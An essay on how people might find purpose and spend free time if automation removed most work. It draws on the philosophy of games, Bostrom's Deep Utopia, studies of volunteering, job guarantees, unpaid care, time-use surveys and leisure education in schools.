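Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the argument is ambiguous, since in its weak version such gaps are only possible. People could still achieve things elsewhere, and losing to a machine does not always spoil a game. Millions of people still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since 1997.

Danaher and Nyholm add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. For example, a cook who ties one hand behind her back does not make better soup. Danaher and Nyholm still accept that Lee's Go titles were achievements because they showed rare abilities, even though games are full of arbitrary difficulties. The difference from the cook may be that every Go player faces the same difficulties, so winning shows the winner's ability.

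### A life of games

The Marginalian (2026) quotes the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal anyone can understand without knowing golf. The rules forbid the easiest method, carrying the ball there, and she accepts them because there would be no golf without them.

In Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978), the idle grasshopper from the fable argues that if machines met every need, playing games would be the only thing left to do. A man who built a house by hand when he could have had one at the press of a button would be playing a game. So would a scientist who refused to look up an answer that the computers already had.

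But Suits evidently noticed the main objection to his own utopia. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which the builder and the scientist decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually ban the machines. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* treats the book's ambiguity as one of its strengths.

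Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) recommends a life of games more firmly. He admits that automation will go beyond the jobs people dislike and may take over scientific discovery and charitable work, which give many people their sense of purpose. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he considers merging humans with machines so that people can keep up, but doubts this would be practical. If it worked, it might also draw people back into jobs, which he thinks are bad for most of them.

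Danaher adds to Suits's definition the requirement that a game be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose except by accident. He points out that the skills, friendships and disappointments within a game are still real.

Danaher's best argument is that people could practise a craft without having to sell what they make. A joiner with a secure income could spend a month on a single chair instead of having to finish it on time and at a price people will pay. Danaher also hopes that games would give people more of what Arendt called action, meaning doing new things with others in public. Games are a weak substitute, because a chess club decides almost nothing that affects people outside it. Arendt's idea better supports giving people time for politics.

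Danaher has two answers to the fear of idleness. He thinks idleness can be a good way to live, because an idle person is free from other people's demands. He also cites basic-income experiments as evidence that people given free money improve themselves and their families. This second answer now looks weaker, because the American trial by Vivalt and colleagues, published five years later, found no increase in self-improvement.

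### Bostrom's solved world

A joiner with a secure income still needs practice to become good at his craft. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort serves no practical purpose, not even learning a skill.

Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book explains its distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do people's jobs, and deep redundancy, in which people's private efforts become pointless too. For example, tiny robots could exercise a man's muscles while he slept, and a machine could put French straight into his brain. In a passage quoted in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that parents might slightly harm their children by raising them themselves, because an AI would do it better.

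In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says a life organised around free time could still be good because people could have intense pleasure and combine it with richer experiences, such as understanding a truth or looking at something beautiful. He adds that they could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do, by adopting a goal that includes limits on how they may reach it.

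Some purposes would be less artificial because they come from other people. Suppose Ann wants her brother Ben to sing at her wedding. If Ben cares about what Ann wants, he has to sing himself, since a robot with a better voice would not give her what she asked for. Traditions can work in the same way, because a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up the tradition. Bostrom thinks people would notice many such "quiet values" once urgent needs no longer took up their attention.

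Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this contrived, particularly the idea that people might adopt wishes to give each other something to do. The review also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, nobody would need to hold the contest. Such predictions are a serious problem for weightlifting but less so for football, where the result depends on how 22 players respond to one another.

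Hammerton points out that, on one prominent theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do under deep redundancy. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against rival views or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

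Deep redundancy would require machines that can rebuild bodies and edit brains. A leisure society needs only machines that do most jobs, so people would still have to practise the piano to play it.

### The wish to be needed

"People need to be needed," the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson says in Farsight's *Freedom From Work*. She accepts that some people could find meaning in pure leisure, but thinks a society in which nobody does any work, paid or unpaid, would be dystopian. *Good Work* similarly argues that people mostly want the other goods of work, such as self-realisation, only if part of their life is about the good of others. A retired nurse, for example, may enjoy playing bridge but still miss the ward because nobody depends on her to play.

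Danaher replies that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars are safer, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk for his own satisfaction. The same would apply to a surgeon who wanted to keep operating after machines had become better at it. A decent firefighter likewise hopes there will be no fires, even though fires make her useful.

This shows that people should not keep others in need so as to feel useful, but it does not reduce the loss of no longer being needed. A better reply is that people can be needed without being the best at anything. A village football team short of a goalkeeper would not solve its problem with a machine that saves every shot. A widower may want to talk to his old friend rather than to a wiser stranger. Bostrom's wedding singer is in the same position, since other people want him in particular.

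The reply is much weaker for people with few friends or relatives, who now often get their sense of being useful from strangers at work. It also depends on people continuing to want each other's company. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, said a friend of his still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that she didn't feel this way about all her friends.

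### Roles that could carry standing

A role gives someone standing only if other people respect it. The philosopher Michael Sandel uses "contributive justice" to mean recognising what people contribute to society. According to Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he thinks many working people resent how much prestige goes to those who manage money instead of those who make useful things. A leisure society would have to give some of that prestige to people who earn nothing.

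Several existing roles could carry it, though none would suit everybody.

| Role | What it can supply | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A daily routine and someone who needs you | People with nobody to care for, and people with so much care to do that they have time for nothing else |
| Volunteering | Company, thanks and a useful task | People in poor health, and people nobody thinks to ask |
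| Civic service | A full timetable, a team and public respect | Parents who can't leave home, and people who dislike taking orders |
| Craft | Excellence, and something to show for it | People who want company, or have no space for a workshop |
| Sport | Excellence, a team and a calendar of matches | People who are injured, frail or always picked last |
| Research | Hard problems and the respect of experts | People without years of training, and perhaps everyone once AI is far ahead |
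| Religious life | A weekly rhythm, a community and duties nobody can delegate | People who don't believe, or whose congregation rejects them |

Research is the role that depends most on machines remaining less capable than people, at least for those who want to discover something new. Amateurs may still have a role in work that consists of being somewhere and noticing things, such as counting the swifts in a village or recording what its oldest residents remember. Sensors could count the swifts, but the residents might not want to tell their stories to a recording device.

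Religious life seems better protected from automation, since a machine cannot fast for a believer. But much of its benefit may come from the other people who attend. The sociologist Chaeyoon Lim and the political scientist Robert Putnam found in 2010 that Americans who attended services every week and had several close friends in the congregation were much more satisfied with their lives than weekly attenders who had none. Other kinds of club might therefore offer similar benefits, provided that they meet as often and people stay for as long.

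### What volunteering does

Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to have greater life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose, and better physical and mental health. Volunteering for more than two hours a week adds little. The benefits are larger for people who do several kinds of task and feel appreciated. If volunteering causes these benefits, a leisure society would not have to replace all forty hours of the working week with equally worthy activity.

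A 2013 review by Jenkinson and colleagues found that volunteers were 22 per cent less likely than non-volunteers to die during the studies that tracked them. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain some of the lower death rate. The review also found signs of less depression and greater life satisfaction among volunteers, but experiments did not confirm these benefits.

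Most of the evidence on small amounts of volunteering comes from pensioners, and an hour a week at a food bank may do much less for a young person without a career to look back on. If everyone had a decent income, food banks would close, and volunteers would have to spend more of their time on problems that money does not solve, such as loneliness.

### Public work and guaranteed jobs

Civic service takes up far more of a person's week. Between 1933 and 1942, about three million young American men lived in Civilian Conservation Corps camps, where they planted trees and built paths in national parks. The government paid them $30 a month and sent most of it to their families.

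Research cited by Chan and colleagues found that men in the Corps grew taller, and that the programme lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. It had no visible effect on their wages or employment in the short run, so evaluators would probably have judged it a failure after two years.

It is hard to know how much of this came from having useful work. The researchers mainly compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The camps also gave poor, often underfed young men regular meals and medical care, which would explain the extra height better than a sense of purpose. A randomised experiment in the 1990s with the Job Corps, a later American training programme, had similar results, which makes it less likely that the men who stayed were simply healthier to begin with.

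In October 2020 the regional employment service began an experiment in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year. Those who chose to take part trained for about two months, then took either a subsidised job with a private employer or a newly created job, such as restoring furniture or looking after public gardens. The service expected each place to cost about €30,000 a year, roughly what it cost to keep someone unemployed.

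The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start work either at once or four months later, which let them compare people with a job and people still waiting for one. They also compared the town with similar towns. Participants gained income and security, and reported more time structure, social contact, status and shared purpose. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and people still waiting for a job already felt better than similar unemployed people elsewhere.

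These participants got higher pay and a job together, so the study can't separate the effects. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated them in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The work improved mental wellbeing much more than the money alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the gain would probably be smaller in a town with clubs and libraries.

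Both schemes offered jobs that people could believe were useful. If a machine could tidy Gramatneusiedl's gardens overnight, a guaranteed job tidying them would be closer to a game, and officials might be tempted to leave the machine unused. The Grasshopper's vision ended in much the same way. A guaranteed job is therefore most useful while there is still work that needs people. Work that people want a human to do, such as visiting the housebound, would also be a safer choice.

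### Who does the unpaid care

People already do a great deal of useful work outside employment, most of it unpaid. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework every day, equivalent to two billion people working eight hours each. Women do 76 per cent of it, averaging 4 hours 25 minutes a day compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for men.

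Caring for others can give a person a strong sense of being needed, but the amount of care matters. Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who are a child's main carer are often under more stress. In both American and Chinese studies, the strain is greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers, perhaps because fewer men grew up expecting to look after children.

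Because care is divided unequally, time off paid work may not be free time. Suppose a mother and father both cut their working week from five days to four, and the family saves money by cancelling the nursery on Fridays. If she looks after the child while he goes fishing, only he gains a day of free time. The sociologists Margaret Gough and Alexandra Killewald found that in American couples, wives who lost their jobs took on about twice as much extra housework as husbands who lost theirs.

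Shorter hours do not always have this result. Jungmin Lee and colleagues (2012) found that after Japan and South Korea cut the standard working week by law, people on average used the time they gained for leisure, sleep and personal care, and did no more housework than before. In the British four-day-week trial of 2022, men spent 27 per cent more time looking after children and women 13 per cent more. But men had been doing less childcare to begin with, and they did not take on a larger share of the housework.

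### Paying for care, sharing it or automating it

Paying carers would recognise their work and make them less dependent on a partner. In the 1970s the Wages for Housework campaign demanded that governments do this. Governments that pay carers tend to pay very little. In 2025 Britain's Carer's Allowance was £83.30 a week for at least 35 hours of care, or at most about £2.40 an hour. Paying market rates would be expensive. Britain's statistics office valued all unpaid household work in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, about 63 per cent of the country's output.

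Payment can also make the division of care between men and women more rigid. In 1998 Norway began paying parents of small children who did not use a public nursery. Mothers then did less paid work, while fathers' hours hardly changed. A basic income doesn't reward people for staying at home and, unlike a participation income, doesn't require anyone to check who is caring for whom. But a woman who nurses her mother-in-law would receive the same amount as her husband who doesn't help.

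The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1994 that paying carers well would still leave care as women's work. She wanted employers and governments to assume that every worker also has people to look after. A leisure society would make this easier, because a father who works fifteen hours a week would have time to cook.

A man with more free time will not necessarily cook, but policy can influence habits. In 2006 Quebec reserved up to five weeks of paid parental leave for fathers, which a family lost if the father did not take them. The economist Ankita Patnaik found that the number of fathers taking leave more than tripled. Years later, fathers covered by the reform were still doing more housework than those whose children were born before it, and mothers were doing more paid work. A few weeks alone with a baby may teach a man to do tasks he would otherwise have left to his wife. The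 policy does not help single mothers who have nobody at home to share the work.

Machines could reduce the total amount of work, but they have not always done so. The sociologist Joann Vanek calculated in 1974 that American women without jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, even though most had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners in between. Families had begun to expect cleaner clothes and houses, and many no longer sent their washing out or employed a maid. Housework fell later, as more women took jobs.

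In a study published in 2023 by researchers from Oxford and Tokyo, 65 AI experts predicted that within ten years machines would be able to take over an average of 39 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. The figure was 59 per cent for grocery shopping but 21 per cent for the physical care of children. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a Japanese care home try out a robot that lifted residents. They stopped using it within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with the residents. Better robots may solve that problem, but some residents may still want a person to help them dress.

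Families could therefore leave the laundry and shopping to machines and keep the care that people want from one another. This would give many people a useful role outside employment. That care might still be divided unequally. If mothers are still usually the ones who get up at night with the baby, they could have much less work overall but still do most of what remains.

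## Learning to use free time

If machines took over the laundry and the shopping, and couples shared the remaining care, both parents might have three free hours every evening. If present habits held, they would spend about half of that time watching television. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025 and asked how they had spent the previous day. Americans spent an average of 5.2 hours a day on free-time activities, including 2.6 hours watching television.

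### Where extra hours go

Full-time workers had 4.0 hours of free-time activities a day, and people without jobs had 6.7. The first column of figures in the table shows what full-time workers do more of at weekends and on holidays than on weekdays. The second shows what people without jobs do more of than full-time workers do.

| Extra minutes a day | Full-time workers at weekends | People without jobs |
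|---|---|---|
| Television | 74 | 99 |
| Socialising | 37 | 7 |
| Games and computer use | 19 | 17 |
| Reading | 4 | 14 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 7 | 11 |
| Sport and exercise | 6 | 6 |
| Other, including travel | 21 | 7 |
| Total (before rounding) | 167 | 160 |

Workers at the weekend and people without jobs gain about the same amount of time, but the workers spend over a fifth of it with other people and those without jobs only about 4 per cent. Other people's work schedules are probably part of the reason. People without jobs socialise for 32 minutes on a weekday and 55 minutes on a weekend day, when more of their friends are off work. If most adults had their weekdays free, people might spend some of the extra television time with others instead.

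That isn't certain, because Americans have been seeing less of each other anyway. On an average day in 2015, 38 per cent spent some time socialising, but by 2025 only 30 per cent did. The comparison with people without jobs is also rough, since many of them are old or ill. And the survey counts only a person's main activity, so someone who irons while watching a drama is recorded only as ironing.

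Better evidence comes from people whose working hours changed. In 2013 the economists Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis compared American states where paid work fell by different amounts around the recession of 2007–09. People spent about half of the lost working time on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 per cent on housework.

Retirement looks similar. Americans aged 65 to 74 spend 101 more minutes a day on free-time activities than those aged 55 to 64. They watch 68 more minutes of television, read for 15 more minutes and socialise slightly less.

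Working-age Americans gained between five and seven hours of leisure a week from 1965 to 2003, depending on whether the count includes sleep, meals and childcare. The time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey found that people spent almost all the free time they gained in the first two decades of that period watching television.

### More time, but not always better time

Less-educated Americans gained the most leisure. In 1965, men who had gone no further than high school had almost exactly as much leisure as men with more education. By 2003 their working week, counting breaks and commuting, had fallen by about 14 hours, compared with less than nine for the more educated men. Some of the less-educated men's extra leisure was unwelcome, because fewer of them had jobs.

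In 2025, high-school graduates who had not gone to college spent 5.7 hours a day on free-time activities, and people with advanced degrees spent 4.4. Television accounts for the whole gap. Without it, the two groups spent 2.3 and 2.4 hours respectively, though those with advanced degrees read for more than twice as long.

Gimenez-Nadal and Gershuny studied the quality of free time using diaries that record the order of the day's activities. They measured how much free time people had without doing something else at the same time, how much they spent with others and how often something interrupted it. Less-educated people's free time had grown relative to other people's but had worsened in quality, and television alone did not explain this. For example, a delivery driver may have an hour off in total, but if it comes as four separate quarter-hours between jobs, each break is too short for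 a game of tennis with his wife.

### Games and chatbots

Young men have spent much of their extra free time on computers. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) found that American men aged 21 to 30 spent 60 per cent more time on games and other recreational computing in 2014–17 than in 2004–07, an increase of 2.7 hours a week. They also worked less. Either change could have contributed to the other, because men who lose work have more time to play, and better games make working less more tempting.

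To separate the effect of extra free time from that of better games and computers, Aguiar and colleagues first estimated how gaming responds to free time, whatever its cause, by comparing states and industries where working hours had changed by different amounts. When a young man's free time grew by 10 per cent, his gaming grew by about 25 per cent. They call gaming a leisure luxury because its share of free time rises as free time grows, just as holidays take a larger share of a family's budget as the budget grows. The extra free time alone would have raised young men's gaming by 22 per cent, and they attributed the remaining 38 percentage points of the increase to better games and computers.

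Better video games reduced young men's working hours by an estimated 2.2 per cent, or a little under an hour in a 40-hour week. That is nearly half of the fall in this group's hours between 2004 and 2017, although better games explain little of the sharp drop during the recession.

The method counts any general change in taste as an improvement in technology, so it can't rule out the explanation Kimbrough prefers in *Xboxes and Ex-workers*, that gaming became more acceptable for grown men, especially those without jobs. He also finds that gaming mostly replaced other time on electronic devices. A man who used to watch quiz shows and now plays online with friends every week may be better off.

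AI chatbots are a newer way to pass the time. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for fun, 10 per cent for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figures were 33, 20 and 7 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). In this age group, 25 per cent said chatbots helped their creativity and 20 per cent said they hurt it. McClain, Anderson and colleagues report that 47 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots for fun by autumn 2025, and 16 per cent for casual conversation.

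These surveys count people who ever do such things, so they provide little information about hours. EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026), a commercial forecast, puts average time on AI platforms at 16 minutes a day, including work use. In its forecast, those minutes add to other screen time. An AI companion that talks well about anything at any hour could also be a leisure luxury, but nobody has estimated this yet.

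Spence (2026) argues in *The Future of Leisure* that online platforms will capture freed time unless something gives that time structure, income and status. Television had much the same effect decades earlier, without personalised feeds, so the platforms can't be the whole explanation.

### Why leisure might need teaching

The economist Tibor Scitovsky offered another explanation in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). Some pleasures, such as watching television, are easy from the start, while others, such as playing the violin, require skill and are unpleasant to practice at first. Scitovsky thought Americans had trained carefully for their jobs but hardly at all for their pleasures, so they chose comfortable pastimes and were bored by them.

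Aristotle had drawn a similar conclusion about schools, a word that comes from *scholē*, the Greek for leisure. He wanted children to receive some education "not as being useful or necessary, but because it is liberal and noble". Music was his main example. He thought boys should learn to play well enough to judge a performance, but not learn the tricks professionals used to win contests.

In *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey objected to the class system behind this ideal. Free Greeks studied for leisure while slaves learned to be useful, and he thought modern schools repeated the pattern when they taught literature to future managers and metalwork to future factory hands. He wanted every child to learn through practical activities that led to science and history, as growing beans can lead to botany. He also wrote that education had "no more serious responsibility"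 than providing for the enjoyment of leisure.

Dewey's point becomes more useful if jobs become scarce. A carpentry class that doesn't lead to a job can still equip people to make furniture for forty years, so a school that dropped everything "vocational" would lose some of its best lessons for free time.

### The worthy use of leisure

In 1918, two years after Dewey's book, a commission of the US National Education Association published *Cardinal Principles of Secondary Education*. It made "worthy use of leisure" one of seven aims for high schools, alongside health, basic skills, family life, vocation, citizenship and ethical character. The commission wanted schools to organise social activities and to teach literature, art and music so that pupils would enjoy them. It also warned that bad use of leisure "lessens vocational efficiency", so it still valued free time partly as a way to produce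 better workers.

High schools did add bands, clubs, drama and a lot of sport. Pupils now fill about eight million places in school teams each year. The commission wasn't solely responsible, because pupils had started many teams and clubs themselves before 1918, and enrolment was growing fast.

The aim faded in the classroom. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government paid for more teaching of science, mathematics and languages, and from the 1980s politicians worried about economic competition. States now usually describe the purpose of high school as readiness for college and a career. Critics such as the historian Diane Ravitch blame the 1918 report for encouraging schools to give many pupils a weaker academic education, which is close to the division Dewey had feared.

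Leisure education ended up mostly in the hours after lessons, where it depends more on parents' money and time. A child may miss out on learning an instrument, for example, because their parents can't pay the fee or collect them at six. The sociologist Kaisa Snellman and her colleagues found in 2015 that participation in school clubs and teams had grown more unequal since the 1970s, as richer pupils joined more and poorer pupils fell behind.

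### Matusov's school without grades

In *Envisioning Education in a Post-Work Leisure-Based Society*, Matusov (2020) would reverse this order and make education itself a form of leisure. He trains teachers at the University of Delaware and asks his students how they would react to a note on the door cancelling a class. Most say they would be delighted, but admit they would be annoyed if a cinema cancelled a film. Matusov concludes that they treat education as a matter of survival, something to get through for grades and a job.

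He calls education for such purposes instrumental, and education that people want for its own sake intrinsic. He expects machines to reduce the need for instrumental education. For example, a Russian friend of his books holidays in Scandinavia with translation software, and so no longer needs English for that. Once a basic income had removed the fear of poverty, intrinsic education could come first.

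Learners would decide what to study, how, with whom and whether to take part at all. They would also judge the quality of their own work and choose what sort of student to be. Society would owe them freedom from want and a place with many things to try. Matusov describes a robot-building club in Delaware for children aged 5 to 18, where some built robots, some wrote programs and some sat under the tables with toy cars. One boy got bored, left to play basketball and came back half an hour later.

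Jobs that still needed people would have their own tests, run separately from schools. A trainee pilot would have to prove that she could fly, but nobody would ask where she had learned. Matusov thinks this separation would let students show their mistakes to a teacher without having those mistakes count against them later.

One student in Matusov's own classes loved an ungraded course but kept missing it because she had a part-time job and exams in other subjects. She called this "self-sabotage". Matusov blames the pressure of survival, and he may be right, since the ungraded class competed with graded ones for her time. In a leisure society, it would compete with television and games instead.

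Evidence from people who study without needing a qualification is mixed. The University of the Third Age, a British movement that began in 1982, has several hundred thousand members, mostly retired, who teach one another without exams. But in 2019 Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3 per cent of participants in online courses from Harvard and MIT finished in the latest year studied, compared with 46 per cent of those who had paid for the chance of a certificate. People who pay are keener to begin with, and many of the others only wanted to look around, so certificates account for less than the whole gap.

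Matusov's freedom not to learn is hardest to defend for young children. A seven-year-old with bookish parents will probably learn to read even if her school doesn't require it. Another child may not, and would then have fewer pleasures to choose from at thirty. It would be safer to require reading, arithmetic and swimming early and widen the choice as children grow up.

### Lessons, classes and places

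PESA Agora's *Work and Education*, an essay on schooling after employment, would put the arts, philosophy, ethics and civics at the centre of the curriculum. How schools teach these subjects may matter more than which ones they teach. If Scitovsky was right, a week's taster course in each of ten instruments is almost useless, because each course ends while learning is still unpleasant. Schools could instead have each pupil choose one demanding activity and practise it for two hours a week for at least a year.

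Grades could matter less without leaving pupils to rely on willpower, because many activities provide other reasons to keep going. Pupils putting on a play have to be ready by opening night, those building a canoe need it to float, and those on a team know the others will notice if they stay at home. Adults respond to the same pressures, which makes singing in a choir easier to keep up than practising alone.

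Adults also need places to start learning, but in England the number of adults on publicly funded courses fell by more than half between the early 2000s and 2020, as governments cut spending and favoured qualifications useful for work. A leisure society would have to pay for courses taken for pleasure, such as beginners' pottery, as well as work-related ones, because teachers and kilns would cost money even if machines made the clay free.

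Public places can change how people spend their free time. Gregory Gilpin, Ezra Karger and Peter Nencka studied American towns that spent heavily on library buildings, and found that visits rose by 21 per cent and children's attendance at library events by 18 per cent. Sports grounds, workshops and rehearsal rooms might have similar effects, especially where homes lack room for these activities.

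From the late 1990s, Icelandic towns put more money into youth clubs and sport, and Reykjavík later gave families a yearly allowance for each child's activities. The share of 15- and 16-year-olds who had been drunk in the past month fell from 42 per cent in 1998 to 5 per cent in 2016, and many more played organised sport. Iceland also enforced a curfew and urged parents to spend more time with their children, and teenagers in many other countries began to drink less too, so the clubs explain only part of the fall in drinking.

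### Whether the lessons last

Adults who had music or art lessons as children go to more concerts and museums, but the lessons may not be the reason, since the parents who chose them often encouraged the habit too. Finnish researchers who followed children for 21 years from 1980 found that physically active children were only somewhat more likely to become physically active adults.

A few studies tested leisure education more directly. In nine rural American schools, Linda Caldwell and her colleagues compared pupils of about 12 who had taken a course called TimeWise with others who had not. The course covered boredom, planning and finding new interests. Afterwards its pupils reported more initiative and said they were better at making a dull situation interesting. But these results were self-reported and came from the first year, and pupils who had just had lessons on boredom would have known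 which answers were expected.

Crystal Bridges, an art museum in Arkansas, provides a stricter test. When it opened in 2011, more schools wanted free tours than it could take, so researchers from the University of Arkansas chose by lottery which went first. They then gave nearly 11,000 pupils coupons for a family visit. Pupils who had already taken the tour were 18 per cent more likely to use the coupons than those still waiting. A single tour therefore changed how some families spent a later free day, but a return visit within months does not show a lifelong interest. No experiment has followed pupils from leisure education into middle age.

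### Other people's pleasures

Even if leisure education works, many people will resent a government that judges how they spend their free time. A man who watches four hours of snooker may already know what he likes. The word "worthy" in the 1918 report invites this complaint, and so does the habit of treating an evening at the opera as an achievement and an evening of video games as a problem.

Adults can ignore a town's singing lessons, but children have to attend school, and somebody must decide what they are taught there. If schools leave out leisure, companies that sell games and videos will still shape children's tastes. A school can reasonably make sure that children have properly tried several kinds of pleasure, without telling them which is best.

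Some people also want help resisting their own habits. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. They spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family, became slightly happier, and used Facebook 23 per cent less than other users after the experiment. In a later study, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that 31 per cent of social media use came from self-control problems. Helping people cut that part is hardly paternalism, because they want to cut it themselves, but this doesn't justify interfering with the other 69 per cent.

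Russell's view suggests that people need little help, because they will take up active pleasures once work stops tiring them out. People who lost working hours in the recession slept and watched television, which counts against him, but they were also short of money and their friends were still at work. The Kellogg's cereal factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, is a fairer test. In 1930 it replaced three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour ones, so much of the town gained two hours a day together. Former workers told the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt about gardening, softball, visiting neighbours and time with their children. They were remembering this decades later, and they had already known how to do most of these activities. After the Second World War more and more workers chose eight hours and higher pay, and the last six-hour shifts ended in 1985.

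Rest and company may be enough to revive old interests. They will do less for someone who never had any, and Russell himself wanted schools to help people develop them.

### Keeping job skills

A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039, and nobody knows how many jobs there will be by then. Schools take a greater risk by preparing her for leisure than for work, because she may be poor if she still needs a job, whereas preparing for work that has disappeared would only waste some of her time.

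That risk depends on how much time schools give up. Two hours out of a 25-hour week, over 13 years, add up to about one year of schooling. Economists usually find that an extra year raises pay by around 9 per cent, so at worst the change might cost someone on £30,000 about £2,700 a year. The cost would probably be lower, because a girl who runs the school orchestra also learns to organise people. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Matusov cites, argues that employers value diplomas mostly as a sign of ability and diligence. If he is right, pupils who all gave up the same two hours would lose even less.

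That trade-off is reasonable for two hours a week, but it is a poor argument for Matusov's whole programme while most adults still live on wages. Towns can start with pensioners, who already have the time and no longer need the job skills. A retired bus driver risks little by taking up the cello at 66, and the teacher and rehearsal room will still be available to younger people if they lose their jobs.
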